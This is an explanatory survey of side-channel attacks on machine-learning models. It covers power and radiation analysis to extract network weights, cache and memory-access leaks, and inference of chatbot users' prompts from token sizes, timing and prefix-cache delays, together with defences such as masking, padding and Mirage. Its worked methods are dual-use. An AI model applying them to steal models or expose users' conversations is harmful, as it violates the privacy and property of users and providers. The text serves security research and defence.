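Suppose the spam filter runs on a small chip with whole-number weights, and an attacker wants the weight of x₁, the number of links per hundred words. She sends in emails with 1, 3, 5 and 7 links per hundred words and records the power each time the chip stores the product of weight and input. On many chips, this power depends roughly on the stored number's Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its binary form. If the weight is 2, the products are 2, 6, 10 and 14 (10, 110, 1010 and 1110 in binary), with Hamming weights of 1, 2, 2 and 3. She predicts the Hamming weights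 for every other possible weight in the same way.

| Links | Measured power | Prediction for weight 2 | Prediction for weight 3 | Prediction for weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 15.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with the power | | 0.996 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

For predictions h and measurements t, the correlation is

ρ = (E[h·t] − E[h]·E[t]) / √(Var[h] · Var[t]),

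where E is the average over all recordings and Var is the variance. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measurements, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest correlation, which is 2. She doesn't need to know how much power a single bit costs, because the correlation ignores units and constant offsets.

Weights of 1 and 4 would have given the same predictions as 2, since doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can usually tell these weights apart at the next step, when the chip adds the product to a running sum. On some chips, she gets better predictions from the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one.

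Once the attacker knows the first weight, she can compute the running sum and attack the second weight. After recovering a layer's weights, she can compute its outputs, which are the known inputs of the next layer. She never uses the model's answers, so withholding scores or even labels doesn't stop her.

### Reading the architecture

To make these predictions, the attacker has to know when each multiplication happens. She can often see this in the recordings. A simple microcontroller, the kind of processor found in sensors and household appliances, computes one neuron after another, and each multiplication leaves a peak.

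In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues summarise their 2019 attack, CSI NN, which measured the chip's radiation with a nearby probe. In one recording, a neuron produced 20 peaks for its 20 multiplications, then one for its ReLU. They could count neurons by eye but could not always see where one layer ended and the next began. To find these boundaries, they measured correlation with the inputs, which is stronger for neurons in the first layer than for later ones. They identified the activation functions by timing, because ReLU, softmax and two other common functions each took a characteristic time.

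An attacker may not need to touch the device, because cloud companies rent out field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits customers can rearrange, and several customers may share one. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) put a small circuit on the same chip as a network for handwritten digits to sense the network's effect on the power supply. They built eight versions of the network, one for each combination of four degrees of parallelism and two levels of numerical precision, and trained a classifier on 640 recordings of each version. The classifier then identified both settings with over 95% accuracy from single recordings, and without errors when they averaged four recordings.

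This tells the attacker how many values each weight can take and how many multiplications happen at once. It doesn't reveal any weights, but she needs both numbers before she can look for them. Lomet and colleagues assumed that she already knows which software generated the circuit and which settings are possible.

### Weights on microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues needed around 200 recordings to identify a weight. Each 32-bit weight could take about 4.3 billion values, but the researchers attacked its four bytes separately, so they had to compare only 4 × 256 candidates. They extracted a network with layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, and their copy had an accuracy of 60.87%, compared with 60.90% for the original. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy was 78.11% and the original's was 78.47%.

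Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of a weight. They first made 50,000 recordings of the device running with known weights, and learned from these what the power looks like for each Hamming weight, including the typical noise. They then searched for the unknown weight that best explained a new set of recordings. The search tested about 64,000 candidates in three stages, starting with a coarse grid from −2 to 2 and ending with individual 32-bit numbers.

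The attack found the exact weight in 99% of trials with 171 new recordings, and in every trial with 263 or more. But all the trials targeted a single weight, 1.43, used in the first multiplication of a tiny network. Fillo and colleagues also practised on the same board they later attacked. A thief would normally have to practise on another device of the same type, whose power consumption may differ slightly.

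### Graphics processors

Faster chips do many multiplications at the same time, so a power measurement combines the power used by all of them. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built an FPGA circuit in which several units multiply the same input by different weights, and measured how much harder each added unit makes it to recover the weights. About 20,000 power recordings were enough to extract the weights with one unit, but 100,000 were not enough with eight. In a simulation without measurement noise, the attack failed at about 15 units.

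Graphics processors run thousands of multiplications in parallel, so attackers use a small probe that picks up radiation from only part of the chip. The 2025 attack BarraCUDA recovered weights this way from an Nvidia processor for small devices, but needed millions of recordings. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, reproduced its conditions in a simulation. With 12.24 million recordings, and noise chosen to match the published results, they recovered 86% of 864 weights in the first layer and 76% of 288 in the second. Like BarraCUDA, the simulation used the true values of all earlier weights when attacking the next one, which made the attack easier.

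In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked a processor of this class, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, more efficiently. They first took infrared pictures of the chip to find the blocks that do the arithmetic, and placed the probe over one of them. These blocks multiply one weight by 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA had predicted the power used to compute one product and treated the others as noise, whereas *Kraken* added up the predictions for all 16.

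They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings. When they also combined three moments at which the chip used the same weight, about 10,000 recordings were enough for the example weight they show.

However, they had to choose the inputs. The chip stored only the sum of four products, and four unknown 8-bit weights have 4.3 billion possible combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero reduced this to 256 candidates. An attacker can do that in the first layer, but can't set the inputs of later layers as freely.

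Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights from a distance. They placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card, with a pane of glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, but they contained much less information about the weights. In each of three weight matrices, the researchers assumed they knew seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

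They do not consider this a practical attack yet. If the other seven weights were unknown, the attacker would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight. She would also have to hold some of the layer's inputs constant while varying others, which a language model doesn't allow because each token has a fixed embedding. The task would be smaller if the owner had only fine-tuned an open model with LoRA. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so only the additional weights would be secret.

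| Device | Position of the sensor | Recordings | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (CSI NN) | close to the chip | about 200 per weight | small networks, with slight errors |
| Microcontroller (*Guess My Weight*) | wired to the power supply | 171, after 50,000 for practice | one, exactly |
| Small graphics processor (BarraCUDA) | close to the chip | millions | most of those attacked in two layers |
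| Small graphics processor (*Kraken*) | directly above the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | all 288 in the first layer |
| Desktop graphics card (*Kraken*) | one metre away, behind glass | 2 million | one of three attempted |

### Why a network is harder to extract than a key

Qaiss and colleagues argue that weights are much harder to recover than cipher keys, even though the attacks are the same. They simulated an attacker who sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step. This attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find an AES cipher key, but still got some weights wrong after 150,000 recordings of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

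One reason is rounding. A cipher is designed so that a small change in the key scrambles the result, but two neighbouring weights give almost the same product, and the chip may round the difference away. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues used, consecutive numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the input is 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.003 both leave the sum at 8, so the recordings are identical. The problem gets worse as the running sum grows. A neighbouring candidate gave the same result on about half of all inputs for the second weight in a sum, and on almost all inputs for weights near the end of a long sum.

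Classifiers also discard information as they reduce thousands of pixels to one label. In the later layers, a neuron may receive the same few values for nearly every picture, so the attacker has little to correlate. She can get more variety by sending real photographs instead of random pixels. A convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions, so she can also use the position with the most distinct inputs. Without this second technique, Qaiss and colleagues could not extract VGG-11, a standard 11-layer image network, from 40,000 noise-free recordings.

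Earlier researchers had often tested their attacks on untrained networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that these were poor substitutes for trained networks. In one of their untrained networks, the numbers grew from layer to layer until they overflowed, and in another they shrank towards zero. In both, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on.

The sign of a weight is also hard to recover. If all inputs to a neuron are positive or zero, as they are after a ReLU, reversing the signs of all its weights changes little more than the sign bit of each result. That shifts the predictions by a constant, which does not affect the correlation. In the last layer, a wrong sign makes the copy misclassify one whole class, which the attacker can detect with a few labelled pictures. In earlier layers, she can try both signs and see which gives better correlations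 in the next layer.

An attacker who only wants a working copy has a much easier task. With 5,000 noise-free recordings, the copy of the eight-layer network was about as accurate as the original, at around 84%. Many small errors disappear because later sums round them off or a ReLU turns both the right and the wrong value into zero. The number of recordings needed still rose steeply with depth.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free recordings for an equally accurate copy |
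|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 would have cost over $5,000 in rented computing time.

Real measurements are noisy. When Qaiss and colleagues added a typical error of 4 bits to each measurement, the smallest network took 200,000 recordings instead of 5,000. At 16 bits, 800,000 were not enough. At 850 bits, the noise level that matched BarraCUDA's results, they recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer and less than 2% in the second from 12.24 million recordings of a trained network.

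### How this fits the successful attacks

The earlier successes mostly avoided these difficulties. Batina and colleagues attacked networks with few layers on slow chips that do one multiplication at a time. The weights in *Kraken* were 8-bit whole numbers in the first layer, where sums are exact and the attacker controls the inputs. Qaiss and colleagues did not study whole-number networks, which many small devices use to save energy, but say that these may be easier to extract.

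Fillo and colleagues attacked the first product of a sum, before there was a running sum to round it. They still met another problem that Qaiss and colleagues describe, that halving or doubling the first weight hardly changes the Hamming weights. Their strongest wrong candidates were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 and 256. They could still rule these out, probably helped by their practice recordings, which showed the absolute power level that a correlation ignores.

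The estimate of 850 bits comes from BarraCUDA and may be too high for newer attacks. *Kraken* needed up to about a hundred times fewer recordings. Because the number of recordings grows roughly with the square of the noise, that is comparable to reducing the noise tenfold, to 85 bits. This is still far more than the 16 bits at which the simulated attack on a small network failed. So Qaiss and colleagues are probably right that better measurements alone won't be enough to extract a deep network from a graphics processor.

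A partial extraction can still be useful. The attacker can tell where the extraction starts to fail, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the rest. She can keep the layers before that point and train the others on her own labelled pictures. The more layers Qaiss and colleagues extracted, the less training data they needed to match the target's accuracy.

### Combining measurements with label-only queries

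An attacker who recovers weights from labels alone must use the decision boundary to infer where hidden neurons switch on and off. A probe may measure this directly. According to Qaiss and colleagues, an attack that Coqueret and others published in 2026 uses electromagnetic measurements to tell whether a particular ReLU is active, and extends label-only extraction beyond fully connected networks.

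Suppose a hidden neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), and the attacker can see whether it is on. The neuron then acts as a linear classifier with two labels, so she can find its weights up to a scale factor by binary search, as she would with a linear support vector machine. She also sees on which side the neuron is active, so she doesn't need a separate method to recover the overall sign of the weights.

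At 11 steps per value, an image with 3,072 values would take about 34,000 runs per neuron, assuming one recording is enough to read the neuron's state. Deeper layers would need more precision. The attacker could also tell a persistent neuron, which is on, from a dead one, but couldn't measure its weights if it never switches.

### Watching memory

A processor constantly moves weights and intermediate results between its arithmetic units and memory. If the memory is a separate chip, an attacker with access to the circuit board can tap the wires between the processor and the memory and read unencrypted weights as they pass, without statistical analysis.

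Encrypting memory hides its contents but usually not the addresses a processor accesses. If the processor reads a block of 100,480 weights and then writes 128 results, an attacker can guess that the layer has 784 inputs, 128 neurons and one bias for each neuron. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of such attacks by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), cites work that recovered the architecture and parameters of encrypted networks from memory access patterns. These patterns can depend on the weights if the hardware skips zeros to save time. The number of values the hardware writes then shows how many ReLUs are active, and an attacker who varies the input can see when that number changes.

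On a shared server, another customer's program can observe memory without any wires. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. In the Flush+Reload attack, the spying program removes a piece of shared code from the cache, waits, and measures how long it takes to load again. If loading is fast, somebody else has used that code in the meantime. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks that use this method on matrix multiplication routines to infer a network's layers from the pattern of calls. Another attack, Leaky DNN, gets similar information from the delays when a shared graphics processor switches between customers. These attacks mainly reveal the architecture, which query attacks often have to assume.

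### Models inside apps

A phone app that classifies photographs offline has to contain its model. The phone's owner can copy the app's installation file and unpack it like a zip archive. If the developer stored the model in a standard format, the owner can load it with the same free software the developer used and read every weight exactly. She needs no queries or recordings, and a network with 100 layers is as easy to copy as one with two.

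Developers can encrypt the model file, but the app has to decrypt it before running the model. The key is therefore either stored in the app or sent from a server, and the decrypted weights are in the phone's memory while the model runs. Someone who controls the phone can pause the app and copy that memory. Encryption still stops people who only unpack the file, and it adds little overhead beyond a short delay when the app starts.

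### Support vector machines

All of these experiments targeted neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately excluded other kinds of models from their survey, so we can't infer how safe support vector machines are from their absence.

In principle, correlation power analysis should also work on support vector machines. A linear support vector machine computes w·x + b, the same sum as a single neuron, and the attacker knows x. It has only one layer, so errors can't build up with depth, and the attacker can choose every input to the sum.

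With a polynomial kernel, the chip computes the dot product of the input with each support vector. For the support vector (1, 1.5) in the spam filter, it multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 1.5. An attacker who recovers these two secret numbers has recovered a training email's features. A radial basis function kernel first subtracts the input from each support vector, which also combines a known number with a secret one. A machine with 300 support vectors and 20 features would have 6,000 such numbers to recover, plus the coefficients and the bias, which is far fewer than in most image networks.

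### Masking and shuffling

Cryptographers have two standard defences against power analysis, and Batina and colleagues note that almost no deployed network used any when they wrote.

Masking splits each secret into random parts. To multiply an input by the weight 2, the chip might multiply it by 7 and −5 the first time and by −3 and 5 the next, keeping the two products separate. Neither product on its own correlates with the true weight. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications and requires a steady supply of random numbers. A ReLU requires even more computation, because the chip has to determine whether the sum of the two parts is positive without adding them directly.

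Attackers can get past masking by combining power measurements from the two moments when the chip handles the two parts. Cryptographers call this a higher-order attack. Horvath and colleagues used the same technique in *Kraken* to gather more information about an unmasked weight. Against masking, the technique usually requires many more recordings, especially when the measurements are noisy.

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. If a neuron has 20 multiplications, each one happens at a given moment in only a twentieth of the recordings. The correlation therefore falls to a twentieth, and the attacker needs about 400 times as many recordings, 80,000 instead of 200. But if she adds up the power over all 20 moments, the sum always includes the product she wants, and she needs only about 20 times as many recordings as without shuffling, or 4,000. Shuffling adds less work than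 masking because the chip does no extra multiplications, although the chip may run slower if it can no longer read memory in order.

Horvath and colleagues expect both defences to hinder attacks on graphics processors considerably, but they did not test them. They also suggest metal shielding, which would stop an antenna at a distance but wouldn't help much against a customer who can open the device and remove the shielding.

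Parallel hardware gives some protection without added countermeasures. The results of Brosch and colleagues suggest that eight or more units sharing an input can defeat attacks that measure a chip's total power. The attacker then has to use a probe small enough to pick up only a few units.

### Encrypted memory and trusted hardware

Encrypting memory protects the weights on the wires and in storage, but the processor must decrypt them before it can multiply, so power analysis works as before. Lomet and colleagues cite an attack by Gongye and others that used radiation to recover the structure of an encrypted commercial accelerator from AMD. According to Brosch and colleagues, the attack also recovered weights in the first two layers, but only for filters with one input channel and one output channel. Hiding the memory addresses as well would require dummy reads and writes. To make a layer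 of 64 neurons look like one of 256, the device would have to move about four times as much data for that layer.

Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that other programs and even the operating system can't read. Batina and colleagues report that Intel recommends enclaves for sensitive models and that Nvidia has also introduced them. The main weakness of encrypted models in apps is that an attacker can copy the decrypted weights out of memory, and an enclave prevents this. It doesn't change how much power a multiplication draws, and if it shares a cache with other programs, they may still be able to time its memory accesses.

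Enclaves therefore suit a locked data centre, where the likely attackers are other customers, better than a camera that an attacker can take apart. The camera's owner could instead keep some of the layers on a server, where the customer can't measure them. The camera would then need a connection to work, and it would have to send features to the server, from which somebody might reconstruct the picture.

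## Overhearing the inputs of a model in use

An attacker who wants to know what other people send to a model has to eavesdrop on them, even if she has stolen the model. Knowing the model helps, because she can run her own inputs through it and learn what signals they produce. She can do the same with a popular chatbot without stealing it, since anyone can open an account.

### Word lengths in encrypted traffic

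Chatbots normally encrypt their answers with TLS, the protocol that protects most websites. TLS hides the contents of a message but not its size, because the encrypted version is always a fixed number of bytes longer than the original. An answer sent in one piece would reveal little, but most services stream answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready, because a language model may take several seconds to write the whole answer.

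Suppose a chatbot answers a question about fever with "Drink plenty of water." and each word, with any space before it, is one token, as is the period. The five tokens have 5, 7, 3, 6 and 1 characters. If every message contains the answer so far plus 100 bytes of other data, the messages have 105, 112, 115, 121 and 122 bytes. Somebody on the same Wi-Fi network can recover the token lengths by subtracting each size from the next. This doesn't reveal the words, because "Drink coffee or juice." has the same token lengths.

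In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to infer the most likely text from token lengths. They first split the lengths into rough sentences at tokens of length 1, which are almost always punctuation because words begin with a space. One model translated the lengths of the first sentence into text, and another translated each later sentence, using the previous guess as context. The models were trained on more than half a million published chatbot answers, which often use the same phrases.

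Weiss and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers from GPT-4 and compared the embeddings of the original and reconstructed texts. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a success.

| Result | First sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The 0.5 threshold is generous. A sentence about foods that help with mental focus was reconstructed as one about foods that help with weight loss, and this counted as a success. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about diet, but not why. But a chatbot's answer often repeats the question or makes it obvious, so even a rough reconstruction can expose what the user wrote.

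The success rate for first sentences was between 30% and 53% on captured traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It fell to 17.7% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Weiss and colleagues found 11 of 16 services vulnerable, and possibly three more. Several providers have since started padding messages or grouping tokens, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) considers the original attack ineffective under current conditions.

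### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper can detect whether somebody is discussing a certain topic without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 phrasings and sending each one 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, and tested them on 20 phrasings the classifiers had not seen.

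Questions about money laundering are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mix of 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, a classifier that caught 20% of the money laundering conversations had a projected precision of 100%, which means no false alarms. For eight models, the projected precision was still 100% when the classifier caught half of those conversations.

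The tests were probably too small to support such figures. For several models, the projected precision falls straight from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half the target conversations. A single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce exactly this drop. It corresponds to 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%.

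So 100% seems to mean no false alarms among about 2,300 conversations. For any one model, the actual false-alarm rate could still be one in 1,000. A classifier that caught 20% of the target conversations would then be wrong 50 times for each time it was right. But an eavesdropper who watches the same person for weeks can wait for several alarms before believing them. The classifiers also improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than two researchers did.

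McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or never replied. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the work, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service now add random text of varying length to each message in a field called "obfuscation". Mistral uses a similar field called "p".

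Microsoft says that the attack is no longer a practical risk on Azure. This is plausible for a rare topic, but less so for a common one. Padding only lowered the classifier's score on Azure's GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%, where the score is the average precision over all shares of target conversations caught. However, those tests contained almost as many conversations about money laundering as about everything else. In the projection for rare topics, a score of about 93% on the same model corresponded to a precision of only 1.5% when the classifier caught 20% of the target conversations.

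### What padding doesn't hide

Padding hides token lengths but not when messages arrive. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. Predictable phrases pass the check and arrive in groups, while unusual words arrive one at a time, so the grouping depends on the text. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an eavesdropper used these patterns to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With little randomness in the answers, the attack succeeded in 77.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the drafting method. With more randomness, one method fell to 24%, well above the 2% expected from guessing.

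The padding may also end before the text reaches the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined companies that build chatbots on a large provider's model. The provider may pad or group the messages it sends to such a company, but the company's website then usually passes the text on one token at a time. Of seven common arrangements, only the large providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were fully protected.

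Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish ten medical topics, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Topic identified correctly |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface | 73.0% |

They also tried to recover whole conversations by looking up similar traffic in a database of their own queries and having a language model write text that fitted the observed lengths. They then sent their guess to the same service, compared its traffic with the victim's, and revised the guess. They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, but their success threshold was again a similarity of 0.5. The medical prompts also had a fixed format, asking which disease from a list matched the symptoms, which makes them easier to guess than ordinary conversation.

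For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own server. They first identified which model was answering, with 95.7% accuracy, which an eavesdropper can use to pick the right classifier for the next step. Once they knew the model, they used the response traffic to identify which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising a text or writing code. They were right in 67.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, but the results and their table give 67.4%.) The exchanges used only 60 different prompts, so they show little about the variety of real questions.

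AI agents may be easier to monitor because they call a model many times per job. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and their classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 85% of the time. Without size information, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not hide what such a team is doing.

### Delay and bandwidth

Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's interface sends 264 bytes of fixed data with each token, and a token averages only about 4.5 characters. Padding every message with between 0 and 16 random characters would therefore increase the traffic by only about 3%.

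Random padding hides the length of a single token well but that of a long answer poorly. An answer of 400 tokens has about 1,800 characters. The padding adds about 3,200 more, but this total typically varies by only about 100 because the random amounts average out. An eavesdropper can therefore subtract 3,200 and estimate the answer's length to within about 5%. Padding every message to the same size prevents this, although she can still count the messages.

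Batching, or sending several tokens in one message, adds delay instead of using more bandwidth. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, batches of five make text appear every tenth of a second, which users would barely notice. But McDonald and Bar Or found that batches of this size lowered the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Alibaba's models already sent between four and five tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed.

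Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, which at 50 tokens per second would mean a new block of text about once a second. The attack's projected precision against it stayed below 1%. Batch size can't be the only reason, though, since Azure's GPT-4o sent single tokens and resisted the attack almost as well.

A service can also inject fake messages at random moments. This doesn't delay the text, but it doubles or triples the traffic, and on GPT-4o mini it worked only about as well as padding. Even with triple the traffic, a 400-token answer would be roughly 320 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Providers can therefore accept extra bandwidth more easily than extra delay, and it makes sense to combine fixed-size padding with small batches and some fake messages.

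Turning streaming off removes the sequence of sizes and times, and Microsoft recommends it to users with sensitive questions. An eavesdropper then sees only the total length and total time, but the user has to wait eight seconds for a 400-token answer.

### Answers that come too quickly

An attacker on a shared server may be able to learn other users' inputs without seeing their traffic. Before a language model writes its first token, it must process the whole prompt, and its intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can store the results for those tokens the first time and reuse them the second, which is called prefix caching. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that it often reduces delays by up to 73%.

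The attacker can measure that saving on her own prompts. Suppose the staff of a clinic begin their prompts with "The patient's diagnosis is" and then name an illness. The attacker sends the same opening followed by "asthma", then "diabetes", then other illnesses, and measures how long each answer takes to start. If one answer starts sooner than the others, somebody has probably sent that text before. She keeps that word and guesses the next one the same way. With 1,000 plausible words at each of ten positions, she needs at most 10,000 guesses.

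In practice, the attack is harder than this. Stored results match only from the first token, so if the prompt starts with a patient's name, the attacker has to guess the name before anything after it. Her own guesses also enter the cache, so repeating a guess is fast whether it is right or wrong. To repeat a measurement, she first has to push the stored results out by sending many unrelated prompts. Some services also reuse answers to questions with a similar meaning. McDonald and Bar Or mention an attack by Zheng and colleagues on such caches that can reveal roughly what somebody asked, even if the attacker never finds the exact words.

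The simplest defence is to give every customer a separate cache. Yan and Zhang measured the delay this causes on their own server. Honest users typically waited about 45% longer for the first token with a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several times as long with smaller models under heavier load.

Yan and Zhang propose Mirage, a defence that keeps the cache shared but hides the time it saves. Mirage counts how many different continuations people have tried after a sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, it delays answers to prompts with that opening so that they start as late as they would if nothing had been stored. It delays every later token by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens look normal too. The graphics processor can work on other requests during the delay, and the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches.

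In their tests on three models, this reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of guessing. Creating more accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the count is kept for each prompt opening rather than each customer. But Mirage leaves the first few guesses unprotected, assuming that a secret worth stealing takes many, while a positive or negative test result takes only one or two. Separate caches are safer for such secrets. A provider could reduce the extra computation they require by still sharing the results for its own standard instructions, which contain nothing private.

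### Other programs on the same machine

Running a language model on one's own computer avoids the network and the shared server, but other programs on the computer may still be able to monitor its memory. The model produces token numbers, and the software looks up the text for each number in a table. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the output by observing which parts of the processor's cache these lookups use. The table could be shuffled while the model runs, but the attacker could learn the new positions the same way she learned the old ones.

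A tokenizer uses a similar table to turn a prompt's text into numbers, and these lookups can expose the prompt even in an enclave. *OTRO* (2026) presents a tokenizer that hides which entries it reads but runs 19.3 times slower. Tokenization normally takes about 7% of the wait for the first token, so the wait would become about 2.3 times as long if nothing else changed.

### Recovering inputs from power

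An attacker who can open the device can measure the chip's power draw directly. The power draw depends on the products of weights and inputs, so if she knows the weights, she can find the inputs by correlation power analysis. The same method lets her steal the weights if she knows the inputs instead.

The earlier example used inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7 to find an unknown weight of 2. Now suppose the first layer of a network has four neurons whose weights for some feature are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a user's input has the value 2. The chip computes the same four products, 2, 6, 10 and 14, so the same calculation narrows the input to 1, 2 or 4, as it did the weight.

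An attacker who wants the weights can run the device as often as she likes, but a patient's scan may pass through it only once. Batina and colleagues reported in 2019 that one recording can be enough to recover an input if the attacker knows the network. This works because the chip uses each input value many times. In a convolutional network with 32 kernels of 3 × 3 weights, one pixel enters up to 288 products in the first layer, so a single recording can contain 288 measurements of the same unknown number. Batina and colleagues needed about 200 recordings to recover a weight on a simple microcontroller. On a graphics processor, where thousands of products overlap and even the best attack on weights took thousands of recordings, one recording would probably not be enough.

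Even without the weights, an attacker may get a rough picture of the input. In *I Know What You See* (2018), Wei and colleagues rebuilt images from the power draw of an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind on handwritten digits, with the network running on an FPGA. The chip draws little power while the kernel moves across empty background, because the numbers in the circuit hardly change. The power rises when the kernel reaches a pen stroke and the numbers change. Plotting the power for each kernel position gives an outline of the digit. This works well for white digits on a black background, but a photograph has few empty areas, so its outline would be much harder to see.

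The attacker may not need to touch the chip to overhear inputs either. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack on FPGAs in the cloud that stole the inputs of another customer's network by measuring power remotely. They also cite work that used a neural network to reconstruct pictures from power recordings.

A linear support vector machine with two classes should be harder to attack in this way. It multiplies each feature by only one weight, so a single recording contains just one measurement per feature. A machine with a polynomial kernel and 300 support vectors multiplies each feature by 300 stored numbers, which gives an attacker who has the model file about as much information as the convolutional network does.

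Shuffling the order of the multiplications probably protects inputs better than it protects weights. An attacker recovering weights can average out the changes in order over thousands of recordings, but one recovering an input may have only a single recording, and can't tell which weight belongs to which measurement.

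## Training records held in support vectors and weights

A training record can stay in a model for as long as the model exists, whereas a user's input passes through it once. Support vector machines with curved boundaries store some training records in full. Neural networks store only weights, but under certain conditions an attacker can reconstruct training records from them. The attacker may also want to learn less than a whole record, such as whether a certain patient was in the training set.

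### Records stored in the file

With a radial basis function kernel, a support vector machine computes

f(x) = sign(Σ aᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ|xᵢ − x|²) + b).

The program has to measure the distance from the input x to every support vector xᵢ, so the file must contain the support vectors. Anyone who receives the file can read them.

Lin's 2011 dissertation, *Efficient Data Classification with Privacy-Preservation*, gives the example of a hospital that trains a support vector machine on patients' records and wants to share it with other hospitals. Sharing it would reveal some patients' complete records, because the machine stores the records closest to the boundary and those on the wrong side of it. These tend to be the borderline and unusual cases. Deleting the names isn't enough to protect these patients, because details such as date of birth, gender and zip code may identify a person.

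A linear machine doesn't have this problem, because its owner can add up the support vectors once and publish only the resulting weights and bias. The spam filter's weights and bias came from a spam message at (1, 1.5) and a legitimate one at (0.2, 1.9), but a spam message at (2, 3.5) and a legitimate one at (1.2, 3.9) would have produced the same values. Someone who sees only the weights and bias therefore can't tell which emails the owner used.

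### Replacing the support vectors with sums

Lin found a way to do something similar for the radial basis function kernel. Since |xᵢ − x|² equals |xᵢ|² − 2xᵢ·x + |x|², the machine's sum (without b) becomes

exp(−γ|x|²) · Σ cᵢ exp(2γ xᵢ·x), where cᵢ = aᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ|xᵢ|²).

The series exp(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + … expands the remaining exponential into powers of xᵢ·x. Each power multiplies out into products of features, as with a polynomial kernel, and the owner can add up the support vectors' contributions to each product. With one feature, the new file contains Σcᵢ, Σcᵢxᵢ, Σcᵢxᵢ² and so on, up to known factors, but no individual xᵢ.

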